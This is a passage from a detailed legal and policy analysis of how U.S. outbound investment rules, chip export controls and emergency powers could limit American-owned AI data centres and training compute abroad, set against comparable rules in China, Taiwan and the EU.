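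Nuclear regulators can also draw on international inspections, which do not exist for training runs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries accept inspection of their nuclear material, and Part 810 takes this into account when it sorts countries. If the United States gave the example project a general authorisation, it would depend on the owner's records to learn that the use had changed. Part 810's reporting deadline would be far too slow for this, because a report due 30 days after the start of a training run could arrive more than three weeks after the project had finished its 10^25 operations.

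## Controls on outward investment in AI today

Of the laws now in force, the American outbound investment rule, Part 850, comes closest to a rule on foreign AI compute. Since 2 January 2025 it has restricted U.S. persons' investments in certain businesses, including some that train large AI models and some that install supercomputers. But it applies only if someone from China has a part in the business. If nobody does, an American company could buy the largest data centre in Brazil without breaking the rule or even filing a notice.

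The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the document that created Part 850, argues that American investors bring managerial help, contacts, prestige and easier access to further finance as well as capital. China has plenty of money of its own, so these other benefits may matter more than the capital. A small shareholder on a stock exchange brings hardly any of them, which helps to explain why the rule exempts most purchases of listed shares.

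### How an investor works through Part 850

No official approves a deal in advance. The investor works out how the rule applies to the deal, usually with a lawyer, and is liable for any mistake.

1. *The investor.* Part 850 binds U.S. persons anywhere in the world, as Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) points out, and makes them restrain their controlled foreign entities.
2. *The target's country.* The target must be a "person of a country of concern", which for now means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A company qualifies by registration, headquarters or 50% ownership, and the ownership test works through chains. A Thai company counts as Chinese if half of it belongs to a Malaysian company that is itself half Chinese-owned.
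3. *The target's activity.* The target must also do something on a list of chip, quantum and AI activities, which makes it a "covered foreign person". A company elsewhere can qualify too, if it has a stake in such a business and gets more than half its revenue from it.
4. *The deal.* The rule covers buying shares, lending on terms that give the lender an owner's rights, entering a joint venture, building a new facility in China and investing in some foreign funds.
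5. *Exceptions.* Besides listed shares, these include buying out every Chinese owner and financing what an American company's Chinese subsidiary was already doing before 2025. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt a deal in the national interest.
6. *The result.* Depending on the target's activity, the investor must either abandon the deal or report it within 30 days of completing it.

The U.S. government can hold investors responsible for facts they did not know if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed them, according to AGORA's text of the *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024). Officials look at what the investor asked, what written promises it sought, which databases it searched and whether it ignored evasive answers.

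Investors had asked for more help. One commenter wanted a licensing system that would let companies show that an AI system had no military users. The Treasury Department replied that such reviews would be slow and costly, and probably wouldn't lead to the approvals the commenter hoped for. It also declined to list the forbidden targets, partly because companies might restructure to evade the rule.

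### Training thresholds and the supercomputer clause

For a company that develops AI, the result depends on the system's purpose and how much computing went into training it. The table compares Part 850 with Part 851, the successor the Treasury Department proposed in October 2026.

| What the China-linked target does | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Develops AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
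| Trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Ban | Ban |
| Trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban | Ban |
| Trains any other model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Notice | Ban |
| Develops a smaller model for cybersecurity or for controlling robots | Notice | Ban |
| Develops a smaller model for ordinary commercial use | Neither | Ban |
| Develops, installs, sells or produces a supercomputer | Ban | Ban |

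At the speed assumed earlier, the example project would pass 10^23 FLOP in about 1.5 hours and 10^24 in 14 hours. Several commenters in 2024 wanted the general ban to start at 10^26, and one noted that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25. The Treasury Department chose 10^25 because it covered Chinese models capable enough to matter for national security.

These thresholds apply to the company that develops the model. A company that owns chips and rents them out may never develop a model, so the thresholds might not cover it, however large its data centre.

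The supercomputer clause is more relevant to such a company, because it is based on the machine's computing power and size. It covers a supercomputer that can deliver at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is roughly the volume of a hall of 20 by 15 metres with a four-metre ceiling. On Nvidia's published figures, about 3,000 H100 chips, or 6% of the example project's chips, reach 100 petaflops. They would meet the threshold if they were all in one hall of that size.

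An AI data centre is less clearly a "supercomputer" in the legal sense. A commenter asked the Treasury Department to add the clusters of chips that train the most advanced models. The department said it would consider a similar addition later, once it had studied how to spare clusters with ordinary commercial uses. It did not say that the supercomputer clause already covered them. Mayer Brown's *Treasury Releases Proposed Rule To Implement COINS Act* (2026) lists three kinds of high-performance computing in the proposed Part 851, with no separate entry for AI clusters: supercomputers, components designed to enable them, and fast interconnects (the links between chips). A cautious investor would still assume that a hall full of H100s is covered, since it meets the numerical thresholds.

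The clause also does not mention owning or running a supercomputer. A China-linked company that finished installing its machines in 2023 and has only rented them out since might fall outside the clause until it adds more machines.

### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

Part 850 began as a presidential programme under emergency powers. The COINS Act of December 2025 gave it a statutory basis, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. The act's provisions last for seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). They add Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the sectors covered. The listing of Venezuela applies only to the former Maduro government, so it has little effect now.

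The Treasury Department published the proposed Part 851 on 26 October 2026. The comment period closes on 7 December, and the final version is due by 13 March 2027. Part 850 applies until the new rules take effect.

The biggest change is the flat ban on investing in AI developers in the countries of concern. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use that term. The ban would include companies that make ordinary products. A Chinese company would count as a developer if it built a customer-service tool on somebody else's model, according to the definitions in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). A holding company could also count even if it only oversaw an affiliate's AI work. A company that used a ready-made model only for internal, non-commercial purposes would not count.

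The Treasury Department justifies a flat ban by saying that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient" to identify advanced models. This argument has some merit, because developers have found ways to improve models other than using more training compute, and an outside investor may have no reliable way to learn how much a Chinese company used. A flat ban is also easier to apply. But it doesn't try to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, and the statute did not require that approach. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes that Congress let the department set technical parameters for both bans and notices. The government would also lose some information, because Americans would no longer be allowed to make some of the AI investments they now report.

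The department wants to drop its compute thresholds for models but keep the one for supercomputers. This is a reason to prefer a hardware threshold in a rule on foreign data centres, since an owner can check it from the data sheet.

The list of covered deals would change less:

- *New facilities.* Part 851 would still cover greenfield projects, in which an investor builds a new operation instead of buying an existing one.
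- *Joint ventures.* These would count whether or not the partners formed a new company.
- *Loans.* Loans with equity-like rights would still count, and ordinary ones would not. National Law Review (2026) also reports new exceptions for bank lending and underwriting.
- *Small deals.* An exception for deals of up to $50,000 would apply only to those that need a notice. It would not help anyone investing in AI, because no AI deal would be in that category.

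Civil penalties would still run up to the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, and the department could still force an investor to sell. The proposed regulations leave out Part 850's criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

### The example project under both versions

Nobody from a country of concern owns or controls any part of the example project, so neither version applies to it, however many chips it has. The table covers variations on the project in which the American firm or bank invests after the facts change. It shows only whether each deal is of a covered type and has a sufficient Chinese link.

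| Change to the example project | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| A private Beijing company rents every chip but has no say in the operating company's management | No | No |
| The same tenant's contract lets it direct the operating company's management | No | Yes |
| The holding company and a Beijing company set up the operating company together and split it 60–40 | Yes, as a joint venture | Yes, as a joint venture |
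| A Beijing company owns 60% of the operating company and the American firm buys the other 40% | Yes | Yes |
| The American bank makes an ordinary loan to that Chinese-controlled company | No | No |
| The bank's loan also gives it a seat on the board | Yes | Yes |
| The American firm builds the data centre in Shanghai through its own Chinese subsidiary | Yes, as a greenfield project | Yes, as a greenfield project |

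If the answer is yes, the outcome depends on what the operating company does. If it is installing chips and the site counts as a supercomputer, both versions ban the deal. If the site does not count as one, the outcome under Part 850 depends on the training thresholds and uses in the earlier table, while Part 851 would ban the deal if the company developed any AI system. A company that only rented out servers might fall outside both.

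A Chinese customer matters much less under these rules than a Chinese owner. In the first row, a Beijing laboratory could use all 50,000 chips for years, and the American firm's investment would remain lawful under either version, though the firm would also have to comply with the separate export rules. The result differs in the second row because Part 851 would add the COINS Act's test of "direction or control", which a contract can satisfy. Part 850 has a similar test, but only for control by a government.

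In the 60–40 joint venture, the Beijing company's stake is too small to make the operating company Chinese. But the rule can cover a joint venture with a Chinese partner in any country, which is one reason Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Regulating Outbound Investment to Protect National Security* says that no country is exempt. The holding company would enter the venture, so the American firm would have to take all reasonable steps to stop it from doing so.

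The Shanghai case shows that the United States already comes close to banning Americans from owning large AI data centres in China. Even if Americans owned every share in the project, the subsidiary would count as Chinese because it was formed under Chinese law. Congress could in principle apply the same method to other countries by adding them to the list of countries and adding data centres to the list of activities.

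But both versions regulate deals, not continued ownership. Suppose B's sovereign fund sells its 40% to a Beijing company five years after the site opens. The American firm has bought nothing, so it probably has no new duty under Part 850. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) says, however, that Part 851 would cover follow-on investments made after the rule takes effect, unless the investor had committed to them earlier. A home state that wanted its citizens to sell data centres they already owned would need a stronger rule.

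### About 100 notices and one fine

The Treasury Department had expected about 180 investors to file 318 notices a year. It received roughly 100 notices in the first 21 months, less than a fifth of the number it had forecast for that period.

The low figure could mean that the rule worked, because an investor who dropped a Chinese deal had nothing to report. But American venture investment in China had already fallen steeply before 2025, and the forecast may have been too high. Some investors also failed to file. The number of notices doesn't show which explanation is right or whether Chinese companies found the money elsewhere. Some American business groups told Congress that foreign firms could take over any market share that Americans lost in China, which is the replacement problem that weakened the sanctions on South Africa.

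The first fine went to Amidi, the parent company of the start-up investor Plug and Play. In April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled put $92,500 into a Shanghai robotics company. The investment required only a notice, but nobody sent one. The Treasury Department fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the amount invested, and announced the penalty in October 2026. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) dates the fine to July of that year.

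Officials found the deal by monitoring the market, without the company reporting it. That is encouraging for a rule on data centres, which are much easier to notice than a $92,500 stake in a start-up. Still, one fine is little evidence, and the programme is small. Congress authorised up to $150 million for it, but the Treasury Department asked for less than $10 million and permission to hire seven people, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

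Private loan contracts help enforce the rules on outbound investment. *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), an advisory from the LSTA, the American loan-market association, gives lenders sample clauses on these rules for their credit agreements. A borrower that accepts such a clause is answerable to its bank as well as to the law. Similar clauses could help enforce a rule on foreign compute, since few large data centres are built without loans.

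### Outward investment rules in China, Taiwan and the EU

Other governments control outward investment in quite different ways.

| System | Investments covered | What the investor must do | Does it bind individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 850 | Certain chip, quantum and AI businesses linked to China | Stay out, or report after the deal | Yes, citizens and permanent residents anywhere |
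| China | Most foreign investment by Chinese companies | Register first, or get approval for sensitive cases | In part, when residents invest through foreign companies they control |
| Taiwan | Mainland China | Get permission first, except for small investments | Yes |
| European Union | Chips, quantum and AI outside the Union | Nothing, unless a member state makes its own law | No |

China's main rules date from 2017 and took effect in March 2018. A company must register most foreign investments with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, or its local office. It needs approval if the industry is sensitive or if the country is, for instance because it is at war. The 2018 list of sensitive industries included hotels, cinemas and sports clubs but not data centres. A Chinese company taking the American firm's place in the example project would therefore normally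 have had to register the investment but not seek approval.

The rules also cover foreign subsidiaries, which must report any non-sensitive investment of $300 million or more, even if all the money is already abroad. The rules do not cover individuals who invest abroad directly, but currency controls restrict them. An individual may normally exchange only $50,000 worth of yuan a year, and may not use the money to buy foreign property or shares.

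China's experience suggests that a home state can reduce its companies' foreign investment quickly. In late 2016, officials began to hold up purchases that they considered wasteful or a cover for moving money out of the country. Chinese companies' non-financial foreign investment fell by 29% in 2017, from about $170 billion to $120 billion. Officials could do this because companies had to exchange their yuan through a bank, which needed to see the paperwork. An American company can send dollars abroad without permission, so the Treasury Department can't stop a deal in the same way.

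Taiwan's system is the best precedent for rules that bind individuals. Since the early 1990s, people and companies from Taiwan have needed the economics ministry's permission to invest in mainland China. Taiwan prohibits some investments. For the rest, an individual may normally invest up to $5 million a year, and most larger companies may invest up to 60% of their net worth. Fines range from NT$50,000 to NT$25 million (about $800,000), and anyone who continues a prohibited investment after being ordered to stop can go to prison for up to two years.

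Many small investors ignored the rule at first. In 1993 and 1997, Taiwan let owners register investments they had made without permission, and it recorded about 8,000 each time.

The government has also had trouble enforcing its rules against prominent businessmen. In 2005 it fined Richard Chang NT$5 million for investing without permission in SMIC, the Shanghai chip maker he had founded, and told him to withdraw, but he ran the company until 2009. In January 2006 prosecutors charged Robert Tsao and John Hsuan, the chairman and vice-chairman of the Taiwanese chip maker UMC, with breach of trust for helping a chip plant in Suzhou called Hejian. UMC had been offered 15% of Hejian's holding company in return. The ministry also fined UMC, but courts acquitted both men and cancelled the fine.

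Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, was easier to influence. In 2022 one of its Chinese subsidiaries invested about $800 million in the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup without Taiwan's permission. The government objected, and within months the subsidiary agreed to sell its stake. Taiwan fined Foxconn NT$10 million (roughly $320,000). Under the American formula, the fine could have been $1.6 billion. The fine probably mattered less than Foxconn's headquarters in Taiwan and its need for the government's goodwill.

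It is hard to say how much the Taiwanese rule reduced investment overall. The mainland's share of Taiwan's approved outward investment fell from more than 80% in 2010 to less than 10% in 2024, although the ceilings hardly changed. Rising Chinese wages, American tariffs and worsening relations across the strait are more likely causes of the fall.

The European Union has done the least. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their investors' deals outside the Union in chips, quantum technology and AI, going back to the start of 2021. It asked for a full report by the end of June 2026. The recommendation is not binding and was addressed to governments, so it created no duty for companies or individuals who invest.

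The recommendation is nevertheless closer than Part 850 to a general rule on compute. It covers investment in all countries outside the Union, and it includes high-performance and cloud computing under AI. If a French company bought the American firm's stake in the example project, that would be the kind of deal France was supposed to review, even if no Chinese company were involved.

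## Chip export rules that depend on where the owner is headquartered

Unlike Part 850, the AI Diffusion Rule could have limited American companies' computing even in countries such as France and Brazil. The rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025, required an American company with trusted status to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The department never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but no other American measure has come as close to capping the compute that American companies own abroad. The rule worked through export controls on chips, which also apply to data centres that no American owns.

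### How American law follows a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules. They cover AI chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H100 (about 15,800), and some slower ones. A supplier may need a licence when a chip leaves the United States, when it moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or when it changes hands or use inside a foreign country (an in-country transfer). If a distributor in host state B sells 50,000 chips to the example project, it may need a BIS licence even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American.

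Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can also cover chips and other products made entirely abroad because their makers used American technology, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Bosch, a German company, sold Huawei about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software that fell under this rule. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

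A state's power to control goods because of their origin has a less certain basis in international law than its power to regulate owners, since origin is not one of the six recognised bases for making law. The United States can control a shipment from its own territory, but to control a sale between a German company and a Chinese one, it needs another argument, such as a threat to its security.

BIS's 2022 controls covered chips going to China, but Chinese companies could still buy chips through subsidiaries elsewhere. In October 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if they were "for" a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just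 Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also covers Macau.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's limits on American companies

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions. The easiest terms were for the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these favoured countries could apply to become a "universal validated end user". A company with this status could build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment, but it had to accept limits on where its computing power stood:

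- An American company could have no more than 50% outside the United States.
- Any company with the status could have no more than 25% outside the favoured countries.
- It could have no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

An American company with 100,000 identical chips would have had to keep 50,000 at home. It could have put the other 50,000 in Britain, or up to 25,000 of them in less favoured countries, with at most 7,000 in any one of those countries, such as Brazil. It would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 25,000.

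BIS counted all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. If the example project's operating company was treated as the American firm's subsidiary, all 50,000 of its chips would have counted towards the firm's total, although the firm's economic share is 33%. If B was outside the favoured group, the firm would have needed more than 700,000 chips of the same class worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. Rented chips did not count towards the tenant's total, so an AI company that rented all its computing would have had no chips to count.

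The limits were also ratios, so an American company could have doubled its foreign computing if it had doubled its domestic computing too. A ratio like this might have worked well against offshoring, because a company already at the 50% limit could not have moved a project to Norway if it was unable to build it in Ohio. But the status was voluntary, and an American company that built only in favoured countries could have avoided the limit by using a separate licence exception.

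Without trusted status or another exception, a company would have had to apply for a licence and compete for a share of its host country's allocation, which was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, so the example project alone would have used up B's allocation. BIS could double the allocation for a government that gave security assurances.

The export rules also let the United States extend its rules for nationals to foreign companies. BIS required every company with trusted status to follow Part 850 as if it were a U.S. person. A French company that wanted American chips under trusted status would have had to give up the same Chinese investments as an American one. These companies also had to report their chips facility by facility twice a year, and they needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the favoured countries.

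BIS thought that American developers might need large foreign clusters to keep their lead and serve customers well, and it did not object to their building abroad in itself. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, it cited the burden on industry and the resentment of countries with "second-tier" status, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. The announcement came before companies had to start complying on 15 May, so the 50% limit never restricted anyone, and nobody knows how many companies would have accepted it.

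### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Renting chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them had apparently been lawful. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign chips may supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

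BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. (An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments.) It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings.

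Twelve million is only about 758 H100s, or 1.5% of the example project. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems are enough to reach it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If the operating company rented 1,000 H100s to a Beijing laboratory, its supplier would need a licence to send the company more chips.

The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers some indirect customers. A Singapore company that rents 5,000 chips to train a model for a Beijing company can trigger the licence requirement, even though the data centre has no contract with anyone in China. If two unrelated Beijing companies rent 500 chips each, they are below the threshold individually but above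 it together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS has not settled whether to add them up.

Chips already in place are not exempt either. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, even if the machines never move. The operating company could therefore need a licence because it signed a new customer. Sites that already provided "significant" computing to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they are to continue. A site that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions". The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens if an application is still pending.

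The rule exempts computing that customers use only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it. ByteDance might be able to run TikTok's recommendations under this exemption, but not a chatbot. The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Beijing company could rent the same 1,000 chips in Ohio without triggering it.

BIS also now maintains that, under its 2023 rule, chips have always counted as "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing, and it has told violators to report themselves. If a Beijing laboratory had rented 30,000 of the example project's chips since 2024, the companies that supplied them might already have broken the law. This new interpretation is hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014, which a data centre could reasonably have relied on.

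Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House had passed the bill by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it had not become law when the new rule came out. BIS had lobbied for the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and doubts that current law supports every part of the rule. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

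### Where an American parent is an advantage

The same rule exempts a recipient from its new licence requirement if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert the chips.

In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore learn a good deal about how many chips American companies are adding in these five countries, but less about chips already there or about American investors whose stakes are too small to make them parents.

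Suppose host state B is Malaysia. While the American firm holds 55% of the holding company, it is probably the ultimate parent, and the operating company can buy more chips without this licence. If the firm cuts its stake to 49%, the operating company will probably need the licence. So the rule gives the project a reason to keep its American owner. The ban or tax that President Trump threatened that month would have the opposite effect.

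However, WilmerHale notes that BIS did not exempt sites run by American companies from the restriction on Chinese customers. If the Malaysian site rents 1,000 chips to a Beijing laboratory, the restriction applies whoever owns the site.

### Control through chips and control through owners

The table compares the November restriction on Chinese customers with a hypothetical ownership rule, which would require a licence for any American who directly or indirectly holds 10% or more of a large foreign data centre. The table assumes that B is not a country where every shipment of advanced chips needs a licence.

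| Version of the example project | Does the chip rule require a licence? | Does the ownership rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, an American owner and no Chinese customers | No | Yes |
| H100s, an American owner and a Beijing company renting 1,000 chips | Yes | Yes |
| The same, after the American firm sells its stake to B's sovereign fund | Yes | No |
| Chips made without American technology, an American owner and the same Beijing customer | No | Yes |
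| The same chips and customer, after the American firm sells | No | No |

The main advantage of controlling chips is that the rule would bind a buyer of the example project, such as the sovereign fund, whereas the American investment ban did not bind the local buyers of factories in South Africa. The fund may own nothing in the United States that a court could seize, but it will want newer chips in a few years, and BIS can refuse to license them. That threat is weaker if the fund is willing to run the old machines until they wear out.

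A site without American technology would be hard to build. Even a chip designed in Korea and made in Taiwan would probably be subject to American law, because most advanced chip plants use American software and equipment. BIS kept a worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for such chips when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese chips also carry legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of American export rules, so using them anywhere risked a violation. An ownership rule would matter more if other countries developed chips that needed no American technology, and American restrictions give them a reason to do so. The only American rule likely to affect a site with such chips and no American owner is section 744.6, which would apply only if Americans worked for the site or financed it.

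The first row of the table matters more today. If Congress banned very large training runs at home, the American firm could carry one out in B on its 50,000 H100s, and the November rule would not stop it, because no company from a listed country would be involved. Congress could close this gap with a chip export rule requiring a licence for any foreign data centre that trains models above a certain size. But a French company training its own model in France would then need American permission too, and allies would have the same complaint they had about the AI Diffusion Rule. An ownership rule would not affect the French company, but the American firm could still rent French computers for the same training run unless Congress also covered renting.

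## What legal authority the United States would need

President Trump threatened to block or tax American data centres abroad at a White House news conference on 20 November 2026. He first said that companies would not be allowed to build them, and then that they could if they paid the tax. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. Without Congress, the president has some power to impose a ban but none to impose the tax.

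Trump's only example was a project in Finland, which he said he would not allow. He did not name the company, but he probably meant Google. In September, Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finland across four data centre sites (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). Trump complained about the plan at the time, and the Finnish prime minister, Petteri Orpo, replied that he was not "very worried" (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*). By November, Google's work at Muhos and Otanmäki had stopped because the environmental assessment was incomplete (Punto Informatico, *Tassa alle aziende USA che costruiscono data center all'estero*).

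The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not spoken to the president about it. NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties* also reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that he was willing to discuss keeping the most advanced training in the United States, but that ordinary cloud services had to be near their users: "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey". No order or bill appears to have followed by early December.

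### The tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Congress can delegate parts of that power, but Trump named no statute that would let him impose this tax. Existing tariff laws don't cover it either, because a data centre in Finland is not an import, as IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out. The government also couldn't collect the tax on chips as they leave American ports, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, even if Congress approves them.

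Congress would also have to choose the form of the tax carefully. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes, which include taxes on owning property, to be divided among the states in proportion to their population. If Congress taxed the ownership of foreign data centres, each state's residents might have to pay a share based on the state's population, however few data centres they owned. This requirement doesn't apply to taxes on income or on acts such as building or buying, and the Interest Equalization Tax was a tax on buying.

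In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on American shareholders for their share of the undistributed profits of American-controlled foreign companies. The Court expressly left open whether Congress could tax holdings or wealth in the same way. A tax on the example project's profits, or on its construction, would therefore be much safer legally than an annual tax on the value of its chips.

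Trump would also need Democratic votes. From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many Democratic candidates promised to address data centres in the United States, but those promises are weak evidence of how they would vote on a tax meant to keep more data centres in the country.

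### Emergency powers and the foreign interest

The best available basis for a ban is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, under which Part 850 began. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then prohibit many kinds of dealings in property, including its "acquisition" and "holding", as long as a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in it. An order could therefore cover data centres that Americans already own, whereas the investment rules cover only deals.

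The example project easily meets the condition, because B's sovereign fund owns 40% of the operating company and the holding company was formed in C. For a wholly American-owned site in Finland, the answer depends on who holds which rights:

- *A Finnish subsidiary owns the site.* Americans may own all its shares, but American sanctions regulations have long treated a company formed abroad as a foreign national. The condition is met.
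- *A Delaware company owns the site, and foreigners have rights in it.* A Finnish landlord or mortgage lender would probably be enough. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them.
- *A Delaware company owns the land, building and chips outright.* The government could argue that Finland has an interest in everything on its territory, since it can tax or expropriate it. But then nearly all property abroad would qualify, and the condition would mean very little. A court would probably reject that argument.

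Even in the last case, the president could make the project very difficult. The company needs Finnish builders and electricity, and these foreign suppliers have an interest in their contracts. IEEPA also lets the president prohibit foreign exchange transactions, even when no foreign interest in property is involved. He could therefore forbid the company from buying the euros it needs, although a company with large European sales would already have some.

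Presidents have used IEEPA to stop American projects abroad before. In March 1995 the American oil company Conoco signed a contract worth about $1 billion to develop Iranian oil fields. President Clinton banned such deals within ten days, and Conoco withdrew. A similar order has banned new American investment in Russia since 2022. But both orders targeted governments that the United States regarded as hostile, and a ban covering Finland would have to rest on a threat from elsewhere. Trump's remark that China "will take all of them" suggests China as that threat, but a Finnish data centre with no Chinese owner or customer has only a distant connection to China.

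The president also may not use IEEPA to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, including one on internet hosting services. An American owner could argue that a ban on data centres is an indirect ban on what they transmit. The argument is stronger for a data centre that streams films than for one that only trains models.

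IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, used to give presidents more freedom. President Johnson based the 1968 investment controls on it, using an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War. Those controls are the closest precedent for Trump's ban because they covered friendly countries. In 1977 Congress limited the old act to wartime, except for a few programmes already running, and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies. IEEPA keeps much of the older wording, which helps the president, but Congress passed it to curb open-ended emergencies like Truman's.

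### What the tariff ruling leaves open

In 2025, Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that Congress had always granted tariff powers explicitly and with limits. The government could not point to any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

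Under the ruling, a president cannot use IEEPA to impose the data centre tax. A president might try to get around this by banning all foreign data centres and then selling licences to build them, since the act mentions licences. But a licence priced at, say, 20% of a project's cost would raise revenue just as a tax does, and the same six justices would probably treat it as a tax.

The government had also argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers "in kind, not degree". The president may therefore be able to forbid a data-centre investment even though he can't tax it.

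The ruling is fairly favourable to the president on bans. The clause the justices examined has nine verbs, including "prohibit", and the majority described them as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company building an AI computing facility in Finland fits the second description.

The main doubt comes from a part of Roberts's opinion that only two other justices joined. It applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before finding that it delegated a power of great economic or political importance. Roberts saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, and he counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose any in half a century. Owners could make the same argument against a worldwide ban on an entire class of investment. However, the other three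 justices in the majority did not rely on the doctrine, and the three dissenters would have upheld even the tariffs. The word "prohibit" in IEEPA also answers part of the objection, because the government would not have to argue that "regulate" includes the power to tax.

An unlawful ban could still do lasting damage while the courts considered it, because a company choosing a site for next year's chips can't easily wait for a final decision. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

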